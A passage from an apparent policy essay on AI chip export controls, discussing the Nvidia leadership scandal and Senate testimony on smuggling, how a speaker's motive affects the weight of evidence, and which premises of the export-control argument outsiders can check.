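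Huang resigned in November 2026, after leaks revealed his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the company suspected of diverting chips to China. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, saying it had received input from senior levels of the US government and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump telephoned Huang twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board. The administration that decides on Nvidia's export licences therefore also supported Huang's return as chief executive.

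Intelligence officials disagree about whether the Megaspeed executive was spying for China. Huang told the Senate that he never gave her confidential information and did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nobody has established that Nvidia knowingly sold chips bound for China, and its independent directors are still investigating. Some technology executives spread a theory that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark was behind the news reports. Dellinger (2026), in *Sam Altman (Who Knows a Thing or Two About Getting Fired)*, found little to support it beyond Clark's past professional dealings with one of the reporters.

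The affair does affect how far Nvidia can be trusted about smuggling. Nvidia had said it found no evidence that its chips were being diverted to China. On 3 December Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying to protect his sales and said he had spent years "putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang answered that he had said what he believed. Whether or not he lied, his earlier assurances were poor evidence. His argument about Chinese self-reliance depends on what Huawei and the toolmakers can do, which others can investigate, so the scandal does not affect its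 strength.

### What a motive can show

Someone who profits from a claim may make it whether or not it is true, so the claim is weaker evidence. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that AI is speeding up a developer's research. A developer with nothing to gain might report a speedup 90 percent of the time when there is one and 10 percent of the time when there isn't. Its report should raise your estimate to 90 percent. If the developer stands to gain, and would report a speedup 90 percent of the time when there is one but also 60 percent of the time when there isn't, the same report should raise your estimate only to 60 percent.

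Admissions that hurt the speaker deserve more weight. Anthropic said its figures on code almost certainly overstated productivity gains, and OpenAI published agent success rates far below what benchmarks suggested. Huang's admission about smuggling is another example. Claims also deserve more weight when a company faces consequences for getting them wrong. Anthropic repeated its claim about acceleration in the filing for its share sale, and investors can sue over false statements in such a filing.

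A motive says nothing about a premise that other people can check. Readers can test Anthropic's comparison of Huawei's output with Nvidia's, for example, without trusting Anthropic at all. The six premises differ in how far this is possible:

| Premise | What outsiders can check | What rests on a company's word |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Controls hold down China's compute | chip production, trade statistics and court cases | Nvidia's account of where its chips went |
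| 2. Compute sets research speed | economic models and published experiments | how developers divide their compute, and what they learn from extra experiments |
| 3. Faster research widens the lead | benchmark scores of released models | how much of the speedup AI causes, and what unreleased models can do |
| 4. The lead lasts | release dates and independent tests of Chinese models | how much distillation has helped, and how well developers protect their methods |
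| 5. The lead is worth having | the military and political arguments | how well developers can control their own systems |
| 6. Side effects don't cancel the gain | Chinese chip production and toolmakers' sales | Nvidia's view of what it could sell in China without controls |

Premises 2 and 3 depend most on what the developers say, and they also distinguish the compounding-lead argument from older arguments for the controls. Rhodium Group notes that the case for the tightest controls follows if you take the developers' "word" that full recursive self-improvement is powerful and dangerous enough to need speed limits. METR's study gave outsiders access to Anthropic's internal data, which reduced the need for trust despite the redactions. The evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside every leading developer could reduce it further, provided they may publish findings that embarrass the company.
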